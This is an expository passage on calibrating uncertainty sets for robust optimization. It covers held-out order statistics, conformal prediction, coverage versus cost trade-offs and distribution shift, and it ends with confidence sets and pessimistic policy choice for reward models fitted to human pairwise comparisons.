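The box in the ten-asset portfolio needed at least 528 observations at α = ε = 10%, because each of its sides had its own order statistic. If every observation records all ten returns together, the analyst can score it by its worst component and calibrate the whole box at once with 22 observations. The number of observations the scenario method needs depends instead on the number of decision variables. At α = ε = 5%, Hong and colleagues report that it needs 336 observations for 11 variables and 2,331 for 100, while their method needs 59 in both cases.

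The dimension still affects the size of the set. The ball that contains 95% of the draws has a radius of 2.45 for two independent standard normal components, 4.28 for ten and 11.2 for 100. The same 59 observations are enough to certify a plan in any dimension, but the plan may be very cautious. The guarantee would hold even if the shape were an arbitrary guess made without any data, though Hong and colleagues warn that the resulting plan would probably be extremely conservative.

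### Why the shape needs its own data

The proof treats the shape as fixed by conditioning on the first part of the data. The held-out scores are then independent draws from the same distribution as the score of the next observation, so the binomial calculation applies. This is no longer true if the analyst scores the observations that determined the shape, because the shape has adapted to them.

Suppose an analyst fits the mean and covariance of 50 normal components to 60 observations, then scores those same observations. Their scores can never exceed 59²/60 ≈ 58.0, because each observation pulls the fitted ellipsoid toward itself. New observations score about 375 on average. An ellipsoid sized on the reused data therefore contains fewer than one in a thousand new draws, instead of the intended 95% or more. The convex hull of the data has the same problem, because it always contains every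 point used to build it, so checking it on those points doesn't measure how many new ones fall outside.

The analyst also must not change the shape after seeing the held-out scores. Choosing among several shapes requires more held-out data. *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) gives a formula for the amount needed when the shapes are polytopes built from a list of directions. This amount depends on the number of candidate sets only through its logarithm. With 20 directions and at most five per set, there are 21,700 candidates, and the formula requires 2,735 held-out observations at α = ε = 5%.

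This restriction does not apply to the plan. As with the χ² set, the shop may compare as many plans as it likes, as long as each satisfies the constraint on the whole set.

### Reshaping the set around a plan

The warehouse for 72.1 units is larger than necessary, since a capacity of 61.9 is enough on 95% of days if demand is normal with the fitted mean and covariance. More held-out data would reduce the ellipse's radius only to 2.45 and the capacity only to 67.7. The ellipse leaves out days of unusually low demand, and days when one product sells well and the other badly. None of these days would overfill the warehouse, but they make up most of the 5% that the set may leave out.

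The shop can avoid this by scoring each day by its total demand. The set then contains every pair of demands whose total is at most s, and the largest total in 60 held-out normal days averages 66.7. With more data, s approaches 61.9, the exact requirement. This set is a half-plane with infinite area, yet it leads to a smaller warehouse than the ellipse, whose area is finite. Hong and colleagues recommend learning a shape with a small volume, but they caution in the published version of their paper that volume is only a rough guide to how conservative a plan will be.

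For the warehouse, the harmful direction is obvious before the shop makes any decision. Usually it depends on the plan. In the constraint uᵀx ≤ b, for example, the dangerous values of u are those for which uᵀx is large. Hong and colleagues therefore work in steps:

1. Fit an ordinary shape, such as an ellipsoid, to the first part of the data, with a provisional size that covers 1 − ε of those observations.
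2. Solve the robust problem with this set to get a provisional plan x̂.
3. Score each held-out observation by uᵀx̂, and set s by the order-statistic rule.
4. Solve the robust problem again over the set of all u with uᵀx̂ ≤ s.

For a single linear constraint with fixed b, the last step only rescales the provisional plan. The half-space is unbounded in any direction other than x̂, so the new plan must be a multiple of x̂. If b is 100 and the rule gives s = 92, the company can scale the plan up by 8.7%. If s is 110, it has to scale the plan down by 9.1%. The provisional plan doesn't have to be safe, because rescaling with the held-out data corrects it. If the provisional plan passes the held-out check, the new plan is at least as good. The analyst must compute x̂ from the first part of the data alone, for the same reason as with any other shape.

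With several constraints, the score is the largest violation after dividing each by its own scale, so that the constraint with the largest numbers doesn't dominate. The choice of scale can affect the objective. In one problem with 15 constraints, dividing by each constraint's average slack gave an objective of −7,880, and dividing by its standard deviation gave −7,541.

Rescaling does not help with a single constraint whose right-hand side b is also random. Because b is part of u, its coefficient in the constraint is fixed, so the plan cannot be scaled as a whole. If b is always positive, dividing the constraint by b removes this problem.

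The 2021 version of Hong, Huang and Lam's *Learning-Based Robust Optimization* explains why a set of this form is the right target. Let x* be the best plan that satisfies the constraint with probability 1 − ε, and let the set contain every u for which x* satisfies it. This set contains at least 1 − ε of the draws, and solving the robust problem over it gives x* again. Requiring coverage therefore does not worsen the optimal objective value if the set has the right shape. Constructing that set requires knowing x*, so the analyst has to use the provisional plan instead.

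*Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) goes further by choosing the faces of a polytope to minimize the robust loss. Because this choice depends on the data, the method also ends by recalibrating the set on independent data to restore coverage.

### The experiments with 120 observations

Hong and colleagues tested both versions with α = ε = 5% and 120 observations, 60 for the shape and 60 for the size. They repeated each experiment on 1,000 simulated datasets. Every problem is a minimization, so a lower objective is better.

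In the first problem, with ten decision variables, u is a known combination of 15 independent errors between −1 and 1. The competing method uses no data, but it is given the combination, the bounds and the fact that the errors are independent. It applies Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the ellipsoid of radius 2.45 from the earliest robust models. In the second problem, u has 11 components and a Gaussian distribution, and the competing method is given the true mean and covariance.

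| Method | Objective, bounded errors | Expected violation | Objective, Gaussian | Expected violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based bound | −748.32 | not given | −1,190.50 | 0.7% |
| Ellipsoid, held-out size | −785.13 | 0.002% | −924.78 | practically 0 |
| Reshaped set, held-out size | −943.27 | 1.6% | −1,118.27 | 1.6% |

On the bounded problem, the plain ellipsoid beats the Hoeffding bound even though it is estimated entirely from 120 observations. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution between −1 and 1, including one where every error is either −1 or 1. The simulated errors had a standard deviation of only 0.45, so a radius of about 0.74 would have been roughly enough, less than a third of the Hoeffding radius of 2.45.

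The plain ellipsoid's plans were still far too cautious, failing about once in 63,000 draws when one in 20 was acceptable. Reshaping brought the expected violation to 1.6%, which is the average probability outside a set sized by the largest of 60 scores. The reshaped plans therefore failed about as often as u fell outside the set. The violation exceeded 5% in 4.4% of the datasets on the bounded problem and 3.1% on the Gaussian one, close to the 4.6% that the binomial rule predicts. At this sample size, the remaining caution comes almost entirely from the 60 held-out observations. The provisional plan may still have the wrong proportions, which rescaling cannot fix.

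On the Gaussian problem, where the true optimum is −1,193.6, the bound from the correctly specified model comes within 0.3% of the optimum, while the reshaped set falls short by 6%. This is expected, since the model-based method was given the mean and covariance and did not have to estimate them. Part of the gap also comes from the shape of the set. Hong and colleagues used an ellipsoid that ignores the correlations between components, which can make the objective value much worse. In a similar eleven-dimensional problem with only 21 observations for setting the shape, an ellipsoid with the full covariance matrix reached −1,186.86 and one without correlations reached −946.33.

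The experiments in the 2021 version used different problems, but the methods ranked in the same order on the bounded one: −815.06 for the Hoeffding bound, −988.78 for the plain ellipsoid and −1,087.85 after reshaping. The results were much closer on the Gaussian problem, which now had a full covariance matrix for the 11 components.

| Gaussian problem | Observations | Model-based bound | Plain ellipsoid | Reshaped set | True optimum |
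|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 components | 120 | −1,195.07 | −1,189.31 | −1,194.87 | −1,196.7 |
| 11 components | 336 | −1,195.07 | −1,190.33 | −1,195.82 | −1,196.7 |
| 100 components | 120 | −1,193.0 | −832.12 | −1,112.11 | −1,195.3 |
| 100 components | 2,331 | −1,193.0 | −1,168.35 | −1,194.76 | −1,195.3 |

With enough data, the reshaped set outperforms even the model-based bound that uses the true mean and covariance. That bound allows for 2.45 standard deviations where a Gaussian constraint needs 1.645, and it doesn't improve with more observations. But sixty observations, though enough to certify a plan in 100 dimensions, are too few to find a good one. With 100 components and 120 observations, the reshaped set is still 7% short of the optimum.

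An ambiguity set based on the mean and covariance had the opposite problem in that case. It reached an objective value of −1,193.21, but its plans violated the constraint 19.5% of the time and exceeded the 5% limit in all 30 datasets. A confidence region for the moments of 100 components requires many more than 120 observations, and when the estimate is poor, the guarantee fails without warning. The held-out method is safer because a poor shape worsens the objective value without weakening the guarantee.

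### Fifteen constraints at once

Hong and colleagues also tried a problem with 11 decision variables, 165 uncertain coefficients and 15 constraints that must all hold at once. A single ellipsoid for all the coefficients gave an objective of −4,529.51. Separate ellipsoids for each constraint, with a common size set by the largest of the 15 scores, gave a better objective of −6,957.26. Neither version used the correlations between coefficients. The single ellipsoid's score is the sum of the squared errors of all 15 constraints, which is at least as large as the largest of them, so the set has to allow each constraint a larger error. Hong and colleagues prove that separate ellipsoids are never worse when the analyst ignores correlations across constraints, and they suspect the same is true when these correlations are weak.

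The model-based bounds had to divide ε equally among the 15 constraints. With Gaussian coefficients this had little effect, and the bound still gave the better result, −8,927.71 against −7,920.12 for the reshaped set. With bounded, non-Gaussian coefficients, the reshaped set did better, with −1,796.74 against −361.08 for the bound. This suggests using the held-out method when an analyst has little data and no distribution to rely on, and a model-based bound when there is good reason to believe the model.

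Conformal prediction also chooses the set's size from held-out scores, but its usual guarantee holds on average over samples. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) finds that conformal prediction needs more data than a holdout method to give a guarantee with two separate probabilities.

### When the constraint itself is learned

The argument for held-out sizing assumes that the plan doesn't influence u. A larger warehouse doesn't change what customers buy tomorrow, so a set that contains 95% of the days protects whichever plan the shop picks. The argument fails if the unknown is the constraint itself, which is a function of the plan.

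*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers an engineer who designs a water network. A simulator can check whether a design keeps the pressure high enough, but it is too slow to use during the optimization, so the engineer fits a fast approximation to it. The engineer then measures the approximation's error on random held-out designs and adds a margin that covers 90% of these errors. The optimizer looks for the cheapest design that the approximation accepts with this margin. Because the optimizer doesn't pick designs at random, it can end up with one for which the approximation is too optimistic.

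The proof uses a design with two numbers, a and b, both between 0 and 1. The true requirement is a + b ≤ 1, and the approximation is b ≤ 1. The approximation's error is a, which is evenly spread over random designs, so a margin of 0.9 covers the error in 90% of them. With this margin, the engineer accepts every design with b ≤ 0.1. If the objective rewards high values of both numbers, the optimizer returns a = 1 and b = 0.1, which violates the requirement. If it rewards a low value of a and a high value of b, the optimizer returns a = 0 and b = 0.1, which meets the requirement. The share of violations therefore equals the share of objectives of the first kind, which can be anything from 0 to 100%, even if coverage is raised to 99%.

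In their experiments, a margin that covered about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of the decisions the optimizer returned. They propose calibrating the margin on those decisions instead. Before using the approximation in practice, the engineer draws many objectives at random, for example with different prices, solves the problem for each with a candidate margin, and checks the resulting designs with the simulator. The method certifies a margin only if the share of infeasible designs is low enough. With probability at least 1 − α, every certified margin keeps the risk within its target. All the certified margins they checked on new objectives met the target.

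## Conformal sets that depend on what is observed before the decision

A shop that sizes its uncertainty set on held-out data uses the same set every day. But the shop often knows something about tomorrow before it orders, such as the weekday and the weather forecast. A forecasting model can turn this information, called the context z, into a prediction, and the uncertainty set U(z) can move with the prediction. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed in the 1990s, sizes such a set from the model's errors on held-out data. It works with any model, including a neural network whose errors follow no known distribution.

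### A rank test for the next observation

In the split version, the shop trains its model on one part of the records and scores each day in the other part, for example by the absolute error of the forecast. Suppose there are 19 held-out days, the two largest errors are 7 and 9 units, and the forecast for tomorrow is 40. Could demand be 50?

The null hypothesis is that tomorrow is exchangeable with the 19 held-out days, meaning that the joint distribution of the 20 days is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If the hypothesis is true and there are no ties, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The p-value of a candidate demand is the share of the 20 errors, including its own, that are at least as large as its own. The shop rejects the candidate if this share is at most 10%. A demand of 50 would mean an error of 10, the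 largest of the 20, so its p-value is 5% and the shop rejects it. The shop also rejects 48, whose p-value is 10%, but keeps 47, whose p-value is 15%. The set for tomorrow runs from 33 to 47.

With M held-out scores and a level ε, the set contains every u whose score is at most the k-th smallest held-out score, where k is (M + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. The next score meets this condition exactly when its rank among all M + 1 scores is at most k, which has probability k/(M + 1). Therefore

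1 − ε ≤ P(u in U(z)) ≤ 1 − ε + 1/(M + 1)

The lower bound also holds with ties. Papers on conformal prediction usually write α for the level, but we use ε here because the level is the accepted probability that the next draw falls outside the set.

In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) derive the coverage guarantee from this test. In the χ² construction, the analyst tests different distributions and keeps those that aren't rejected. Here the analyst keeps the hypothesis of exchangeability fixed and tests different values of the next observation, so the set should contain the next draw rather than the true distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues also prove that, among all methods with valid coverage for exchangeable data, the most efficient sets on average come from a conformal score equal to one divided by the density of u given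 z. The shop doesn't know this density, but a good model can approximate it.

### Average coverage and coverage for most samples

The conformal guarantee is an average over samples, whereas the order-statistic guarantee uses two separate probabilities. With 59 held-out days and ε = 5%, the conformal rule takes the 57th smallest score, while the order-statistic rule takes the largest.

The conformal set is smaller, but its actual coverage is below 95% in 43% of samples and below 90% in about 6%. The larger set's coverage is below 95% in 4.8% of samples. With 1,000 held-out days, the conformal set's coverage is still below 95% in almost half of samples, but usually only slightly, since its standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats the stricter property separately and calls it training-conditional coverage.

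The average may be enough for a company that builds a new set from new records every week. But a company that calibrates a set once and relies on it for years should want the two separate probabilities, because its one sample could be unlucky.

### How 90% coverage can hide a group with 33%

Chenreddy, Bandi and Delage (2023), in *Data-Driven Conditional Robust Optimization*, distinguish between two properties of U(z):

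- marginal coverage: P(u in U(z)) ≥ 1 − ε, averaged over all contexts
- conditional coverage: P(u in U(z) | z) ≥ 1 − ε in every context

Conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage. Suppose 90% of the shop's days are ordinary and 10% are holidays. The forecast errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 4 units on ordinary days and 20 on holidays. An interval of ±8.4 units around the forecast has the promised 90% coverage over all days, but it contains demand on 96% of ordinary days and only 33% of holidays. If the shop stocks up to the top of the interval, it runs out on 1.8% of ordinary days and 34% of holidays.

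Whenever u lies in U(z), the cost of the robust plan is at most its worst-case cost over U(z). Under marginal coverage, this bound holds with probability at least 1 − ε over all days, while under conditional coverage it holds with at least that probability on each kind of day. Chenreddy and colleagues use this argument to show that conditional coverage gives a conservative bound on the Value at Risk in every context.

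The shop can calibrate holidays separately. With many records, the two intervals would approach ±6.6 and ±32.9 units. But at ε = 10%, it needs at least nine held-out holidays for a finite interval, and with exactly nine it must use the largest error. Alternatively, it can train a second model to predict the error's size and divide each score by that prediction. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) warn from their experiments in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* that such scaling can backfire when the second model adds noise.

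Without further assumptions, a method can have conditional coverage in every context only if its sets are too large to be useful. With a continuous context such as temperature, hardly any value occurs twice, so there are too few records at exactly 21.3 degrees to tell whether demand behaves quite differently there. The textbook regression interval does have conditional coverage, as Tibshirani and colleagues point out, but only because it assumes a linear model with normal errors.

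### More accurate coverage, similar decisions

Johnstone and Cox (2021), in *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, compared conformal ellipsoids with ellipsoids sized by normal theory. They used split conformal prediction because full conformal prediction, which refits the model for every candidate value, can produce sets that aren't convex.

Their problem was to minimize the total cost of dividing one unit among d options with uncertain costs. They tried d = 2 and d = 10, between 100 and 2,500 observations, four levels of ε from 5% to 50%, and both normal and heavier-tailed t-distributed costs. The costs were independent and identically distributed, independent with different distributions, or correlated. They repeated each experiment 100 times and recorded the 1 − ε quantile of the plan's cost on 250 test draws.

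The conformal sets had coverage much closer to the stated level, but their plans were no better. This is unsurprising, because both methods choose the plan that minimizes

estimated mean cost + r · estimated standard deviation of the cost

and differ mainly in the radius r. A more accurate r changes the plan only if it shifts the balance between mean and spread. Johnstone and Cox consider the comparison potentially unfair to the conformal sets, because the normal-theory sets did not always reach their stated coverage.

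Johnstone and Cox also found that plans made without an uncertainty set had lower worst-case costs in both cases with independent costs. This is hard to explain for identically distributed normal costs. If two such costs each have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% quantile is 1.64 above the mean for a plan that uses only one of them and 1.16 above it for an equal split. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that robust plans do harm, and they call for more work on the robust plans' poor performance.

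### Training the shape through the decision

If sets with the same shape lead to similar plans, changing the shape may help more than improving coverage. In *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2024) trained the set on the cost of the resulting decisions.

The main example is a battery operator who must decide when to charge and discharge over the next 24 hours without knowing electricity prices. The context includes yesterday's prices, forecasts of load and temperature, and whether the day is a holiday. The loss is the cost of electricity bought minus the revenue from sales, plus penalties for rapid charging and for moving away from half capacity.

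A neural network produces the set, and each training step works as follows:

1. Split a small batch of days in two, and use one part to compute the conformal radius.
2. For each day in the other part, solve the robust problem with the resulting set and compute the loss at the actual prices.
3. Adjust the network to lower this loss, taking into account how the adjustment changes both the radius and the plan.

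They began with ordinary statistical training because training on the decision loss alone sometimes got stuck at poor solutions. When training was complete, they recalibrated the radius on separate data, which restores the coverage guarantee.

They compared this with networks of the same design that were trained only statistically and then calibrated in the same way. Over ten runs at each of four levels of ε, from 1% to 20%, training through the decision gave a lower average loss for boxes, ellipsoids and general convex sets. General convex sets improved on the best conventional box by up to 42% and on the best conventional ellipsoid by up to 209%. A figure above 100% is possible because the loss is negative when the battery makes enough profit. Since coverage was close to the target for all methods, the gains must have come from the shape of the sets. Training through the decision takes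 more computing time because it requires solving a robust problem for every example in every pass through the data.

*Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* does the same for polytopes. The score of a forecast error is the largest of K linear functions of that error, one for each face of the polytope.

The recalibrated sets came close to the 90% coverage target in experiments on synthetic data and on real data about the energy efficiency of buildings. Their worst-case costs were the lowest or competitive among the valid methods. These sets all have about the same coverage, so a lower worst-case cost is a better guarantee at the same probability. Polytopes trained for small volume were often smaller but did not consistently lead to lower cost or regret.

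Skipping the recalibration hardly changed the worst-case cost, but coverage could fall below 90%. The paper bounds this loss of coverage by a measure of how much the chosen faces depend on the calibration data. The excess cost from calibrating on m observations shrinks like 1/√m, and the excess from learning the shape on n observations shrinks like √(log n / n), so the paper suggests usually giving learning the larger share of the data. In the experiments, however, leaving too few observations for calibration made the radius unstable and could push coverage below the target.

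Finding the best faces exactly is hard even for small problems. The solver proved its solution optimal within 30 minutes in 50 of 80 runs on the energy data and in 3 of 20 runs with a linear objective. The remaining runs used an approximate method.

### Choosing the coverage level from its cost

All these methods take the coverage level as given. Zhou and Zhu instead start from a family of sets of increasing size and estimate, for each size, how often u falls outside the set and the regret of the resulting robust plan, which is its cost minus the cost of the best plan in hindsight. The company can then weigh coverage against regret across all the sizes before choosing one.

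The estimate for either quantity is

(n · average loss + B) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration observations and B is the largest possible loss. For coverage, the loss is 1 if u falls outside the set and 0 otherwise, so B = 1. With 10 misses in 50 observations, the estimate is 11/51, or 21.6%. Adding B accounts for the worst that the next observation could do.

On average over samples, the estimate is at least as high as the true expected loss, but a single estimate can be too low. If the true probability of a miss is 20%, the estimate from 50 observations falls below it in 44% of samples. Zhou and Zhu also give a margin that makes a single estimate valid with a chosen confidence. For 95% confidence, this margin is 4.6 percentage points with 1,000 observations but 25 with 50, so a company with only 50 observations can certify very little about its set.

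Because the company picks a size after looking at the estimates, Zhou and Zhu estimate the trade-off on one half of the data and re-estimate the chosen point on the other half.

The experiments covered a linear program, an inventory problem, a portfolio problem and a shortest-path problem. As the calibration sample grew from 10 to 30 observations, the average distance between the estimated and true trade-off curves fell from 0.09 to 0.06 for the linear program and from 0.11 to 0.04 for the shortest-path problem. Three rules that fixed coverage at 95%, including ordinary conformal prediction, rarely missed the true outcome but had high regret. A company that fears misses enough would accept that regret.

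In the inventory and portfolio problems, some sizes had both more misses and more regret than others. Such a size is a bad choice however a company weighs misses against regret, but a company that looks only at coverage wouldn't notice. The regret estimate also requires a known upper limit B. When Zhou and Zhu didn't know B, they used the largest loss in the sample, which worked in their experiments but is unproven.

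### A knapsack problem in which the best sets contain no data

Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, report stronger evidence against coverage. In their test problem, a buyer chooses quantities of 50 items with uncertain prices, at most 100 of each, to reach a required total weight at the lowest cost. For each of 25 combinations of item weights and price data, they drew 5,000 price vectors from a normal distribution, used 80% to build an ellipsoid around the sample mean, and tested the purchasing plans on the rest.

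They started with an ellipsoid that contained 99% of the training data and reduced its squared radius step by step. The best trade-offs between average and worst-case cost came from sets with at most 12% of the original squared radius. Above 16.8%, both costs rose with the size of the set. The sets that performed well contained no training or test points.

For a linear cost, the guarantees of these small sets are more useful than Kurtz and van Parys conclude. They call the guarantees practically useless because they apply only to prices inside the set. The robust plan minimizes its guaranteed cost, which is its mean cost plus r standard deviations, where r is the radius. If prices are normally distributed, so is the total cost. The table shows what each radius achieves if the mean and covariance are known.

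| Share of full squared radius | Radius r | Set contains next prices | Cost exceeds guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.73 | 99% | practically never |
| 83% | 7.95 | 90% | practically never |
| 65% | 7.02 | 50% | practically never |
| 16.8% | 3.58 | practically never | 0.02% |
| 12% | 3.02 | practically never | 0.13% |
| 2.2% | 1.28 | practically never | 10% |

A set with 12% of the full squared radius contains the next price vector with probability about 3 in 100 billion, but its cost guarantee holds 99.87% of the time. The ball of radius 1.645 for 100 normal components behaved the same way.

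The experiment is still strong evidence against using coverage to choose the set's size. With 50 items, coverage levels from 50% to 99% correspond to radii between 7.0 and 8.7, but the useful radii are all below about 3.6. Even lowering the coverage target from 99% to 50% therefore leaves the set much too large. The gap widens as the number of uncertain quantities grows.

Kurtz and van Parys propose a method that does not require choosing a size. Let W(x, r) be the highest cost of plan x over the set of size r, and let W*(r) be the lowest value of W(x, r) that any plan can achieve. Their method finds the plan with the smallest g such that

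W(x, r) ≤ W*(r) + g · φ(r) for every size r in a chosen range

where φ is a function that sets how fast the allowance grows with r. The plan is never far from the best robust plan, whichever size turns out to have been the right one.

In most of their settings for φ, this gave better combinations of average and worst-case cost than the other methods on the normal data. It took about six seconds per problem, compared with about one second or less for the others. On heavy-tailed data with infinite variance, which the calculation in the table does not cover, ordinary robust plans had higher 90% quantiles of cost than the plan based only on the average.

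### Calibrating the cost instead of the set

Defenders of calibration can reply that the buyer should have calibrated the cost of a plan rather than a set meant to contain all 50 prices. The buyer can fix a plan, compute its cost for each of 1,000 held-out price vectors, and take the 901st smallest cost. By the same rank argument, the next cost is at or below this figure with probability at least 90%. The guarantee holds for any number of items and doesn't assume normal prices. Hong and colleagues use the same idea when they reshape a set around a provisional plan.

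The buyer can also choose the size of the set based on how it performs on validation data. Kurtz and van Parys object that such tests can mislead when the data are limited or biased. Limited data are manageable, because the error margin is known and a second held-out sample corrects for having chosen the size on the first. Biased data are more serious, but they would also distort the estimated mean at the center of every set in the knapsack experiment.

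Zhao and colleagues keep the conformal score but no longer require a coverage level. The company names an acceptable cost τ and looks for the plan with the smallest k such that

cost(x, u) − τ ≤ k · score(u) for every u

This plan's protection does not end at a fixed boundary. Its cost may exceed the target by an amount that grows with the forecast error, and k measures how fast that amount grows. When only the objective is uncertain and conditions such as convexity hold, they prove that for each target, some coverage level gives the same plan. Kurtz and van Parys likewise find that methods based on a target cost return one of the ordinary robust plans.

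Under this correspondence, a small increase in the coverage level raises the guaranteed cost at a rate of k divided by the density of the scores at the current radius. The rate is high where few scores lie, typically in the upper tail.

In Zhao and colleagues' own knapsack experiment, their method achieved 23.2% to 97.7% more utility than robust methods that build their sets from similar past cases. Its average utility was only slightly lower than that of the unprotected plan, which treats the forecast as correct.

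Coverage remains the right target when the company doesn't know in advance which values of u will be harmful. This happens when many constraints must hold at once, when a constraint can fail on several sides, or when several departments will use the same set for different plans. Coverage is stricter than necessary when there is only one known linear cost.

### When the future no longer resembles the calibration data

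Without exchangeability, the rank argument fails at its first step. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that exchangeability lets the permutation test count every ordering of the data equally. If the distribution changes, some orderings are more likely than others, and the company has to weight them accordingly, which requires knowing something about the change.

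Suppose the share of holidays rises from 10% to 30%, while the distribution of demand on each kind of day stays the same. The interval of ±8.4 units then contains demand on 77% of days instead of 90%. The shop can correct this by multiplying the weight of each held-out holiday by three and the weight of each held-out ordinary day by seven ninths. Separate intervals for the two kinds of day need no correction, because their coverage doesn't depend on how often each kind occurs.

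A change in demand itself is worse. If the standard deviation of the forecast error on ordinary days rises from 4 to 6 units, the separate interval of ±6.6 covers only 73% of these days. The shop would soon notice about 27 misses in 100 days instead of 10, because it sees the true demand after each decision. This check is impossible when the unknown is a reward function, whose true value is not observed.

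Yeh and colleagues tested their uncertainty sets for the battery problem under a real change in the data, training on the first 80% of days and evaluating on the last 20%. Coverage fell below the guaranteed level and tended to be worse for the ellipsoids and general convex sets than for the boxes. The researchers suspect that the more flexible shapes overfitted the earlier period. The sets trained through the decision still gave lower losses than the conventional ones, and the general convex sets still did better than the boxes despite their often worse coverage. Because coverage fell short, however, the operator could no longer attach a probability to the guaranteed cost.

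The method of Kurtz and van Parys keeps its guarantee under such a change, because the bound W*(r) + g · φ(r) holds for any error r in the chosen range. But the company doesn't know r when it decides. To turn the bound into a cost that it will exceed with a stated probability, the company needs the distribution of future errors, which it can no longer estimate from past errors.

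## Confidence sets for a reward function fitted to human comparisons

The developers of a language model see which of two answers an annotator preferred, but not the true reward of either answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a reward function to many such choices and train the model to give answers with a high fitted reward. To build a confidence set around this function, they need an assumption about how rewards lead to choices.

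### Fitting rewards to choices

The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt s and two answers A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(s, A) − r(s, B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The likelihood of a reward function is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the observed choices. Developers pick the function with the highest likelihood.

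The formula contains only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes no choice probability. No number of comparisons can therefore show whether both answers are good or both are bad, and the developers have to fix the overall level of the rewards by convention. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, require the parameters of the reward function to add up to zero. Ignoring the issue can distort estimates of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, warns that models trained on the same choices can settle at different levels and so appear to disagree. It adds a penalty that keeps rewards close to zero.

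### The interval for one pair

Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B, and 60 prefer A. The most likely gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. To find the others that fit the data, take each candidate gap Δ as a null hypothesis and reject it if

2 · (log-likelihood of 0.41 − log-likelihood of Δ) > 3.84

where 3.84 is the 95% quantile of the χ² distribution with one degree of freedom. A gap of zero gives 4.03, so the test narrowly rejects it. The surviving gaps run from about 0.01 to 0.81. This is the G-test region for a list of two possible outcomes, converted from shares into gaps. The normal approximation gives nearly the same interval:

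0.41 ± 1.96 / √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.41 ± 0.40

If 6,000 of 10,000 annotators prefer A, the interval is about 0.37 to 0.45. Like the interval for a mean, it shrinks toward a single number as the number of annotators grows.

That single number is the log-odds of choosing A among people like the annotators. It equals a difference in reward only under the Bradley–Terry model. The interval is the same whether the 40 who chose B read carelessly or want something else from an answer.

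If all 100 prefer A, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, and the interval runs from 3.94 to infinity. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by limiting the size of the parameters in advance.

### The ellipsoid for a linear reward

Developers also need rewards for answers that nobody has compared. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is linear, r(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a), where φ is a known list of d features. For a language model, these are usually the numbers that feed into its last layer. A comparison then depends only on the difference in features, z = φ(s, A) − φ(s, B). With θ̂ as the most likely parameter vector, the confidence set is the ellipsoid

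(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ C² · [ (d + ln(1/α)) / (γ²n) + λB² ]

where Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the n comparisons, λ is a small positive number and B is the limit on the length of θ. The set contains the true θ with probability at least 1 − α at any sample size. It is narrow in directions in which the compared answers often differed and wide in the others.

The number γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward the model allows. It is 0.20 if that reward is 1 and 0.0066 if it is 5. In the second case, the first term in the bound needs about 870 times as much data to reach the same size. When nearly everyone prefers the same answer, it is hard to estimate the size of the reward gap from their choices.

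The formula shows how fast the set shrinks, but developers can't use it to calculate a set for their own data because the proof doesn't specify the constant C. They need a large-sample approximation or held-out choices to do that.

The same idea works without linearity. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of whole action sequences, such as a robot's movements. It keeps every reward function whose differences on the compared pairs stay within a limit on the sum of squared deviations from the fitted differences.

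### Pessimism and the data it needs

A policy is a rule for choosing answers. Pessimism means picking the policy with the highest worst-case reward over the confidence set. Suppose annotators have compared two answers, A and C, with a standard answer B. The 95% confidence set for the two reward gaps, A minus B and C minus B, is an ellipse that extends 2.45 standard errors from the estimate in each direction.

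| Answer | Comparisons with B | Share preferring it to B | Estimated gap | Lowest gap in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| C | 20 | 70% | 0.85 | −0.35 |

The highest estimate belongs to C, which only 20 people have judged. Pessimism picks A.

The guarantee holds if the set contains the true reward function. The chosen answer's true reward is then at least its worst case, which is at least as high as any rival's worst case because the pessimistic rule chooses the answer with the highest one. A rival's worst case is below its true reward by at most the width of the rival's interval. The chosen answer can therefore be worse than a rival by at most that width, which is 0.10 for A and 2.39 for C. This makes the guarantee very weak if C is the best answer.

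A useful guarantee thus requires that the data cover the outputs of the policy used for comparison. Reinforcement learning researchers also call this coverage, but they mean a property of the data, not the probability that a set contains the truth. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, distinguish coverage of a single policy from coverage of all policies. Pessimism needs only single-policy coverage, while choosing the highest estimate generally requires coverage of all policies, because a poorly covered answer can have the highest estimate by chance.

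Zhu and colleagues prove that this failure can persist however large the sample. In their example with four possible answers, the policy with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average for every sample size n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks like 1/√n. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the parameter estimate converged in the distance that defines the ellipsoid, but the resulting policy did not improve. That distance gives little weight to directions in which the data hardly vary, and those directions can determine which answer the policy chooses.

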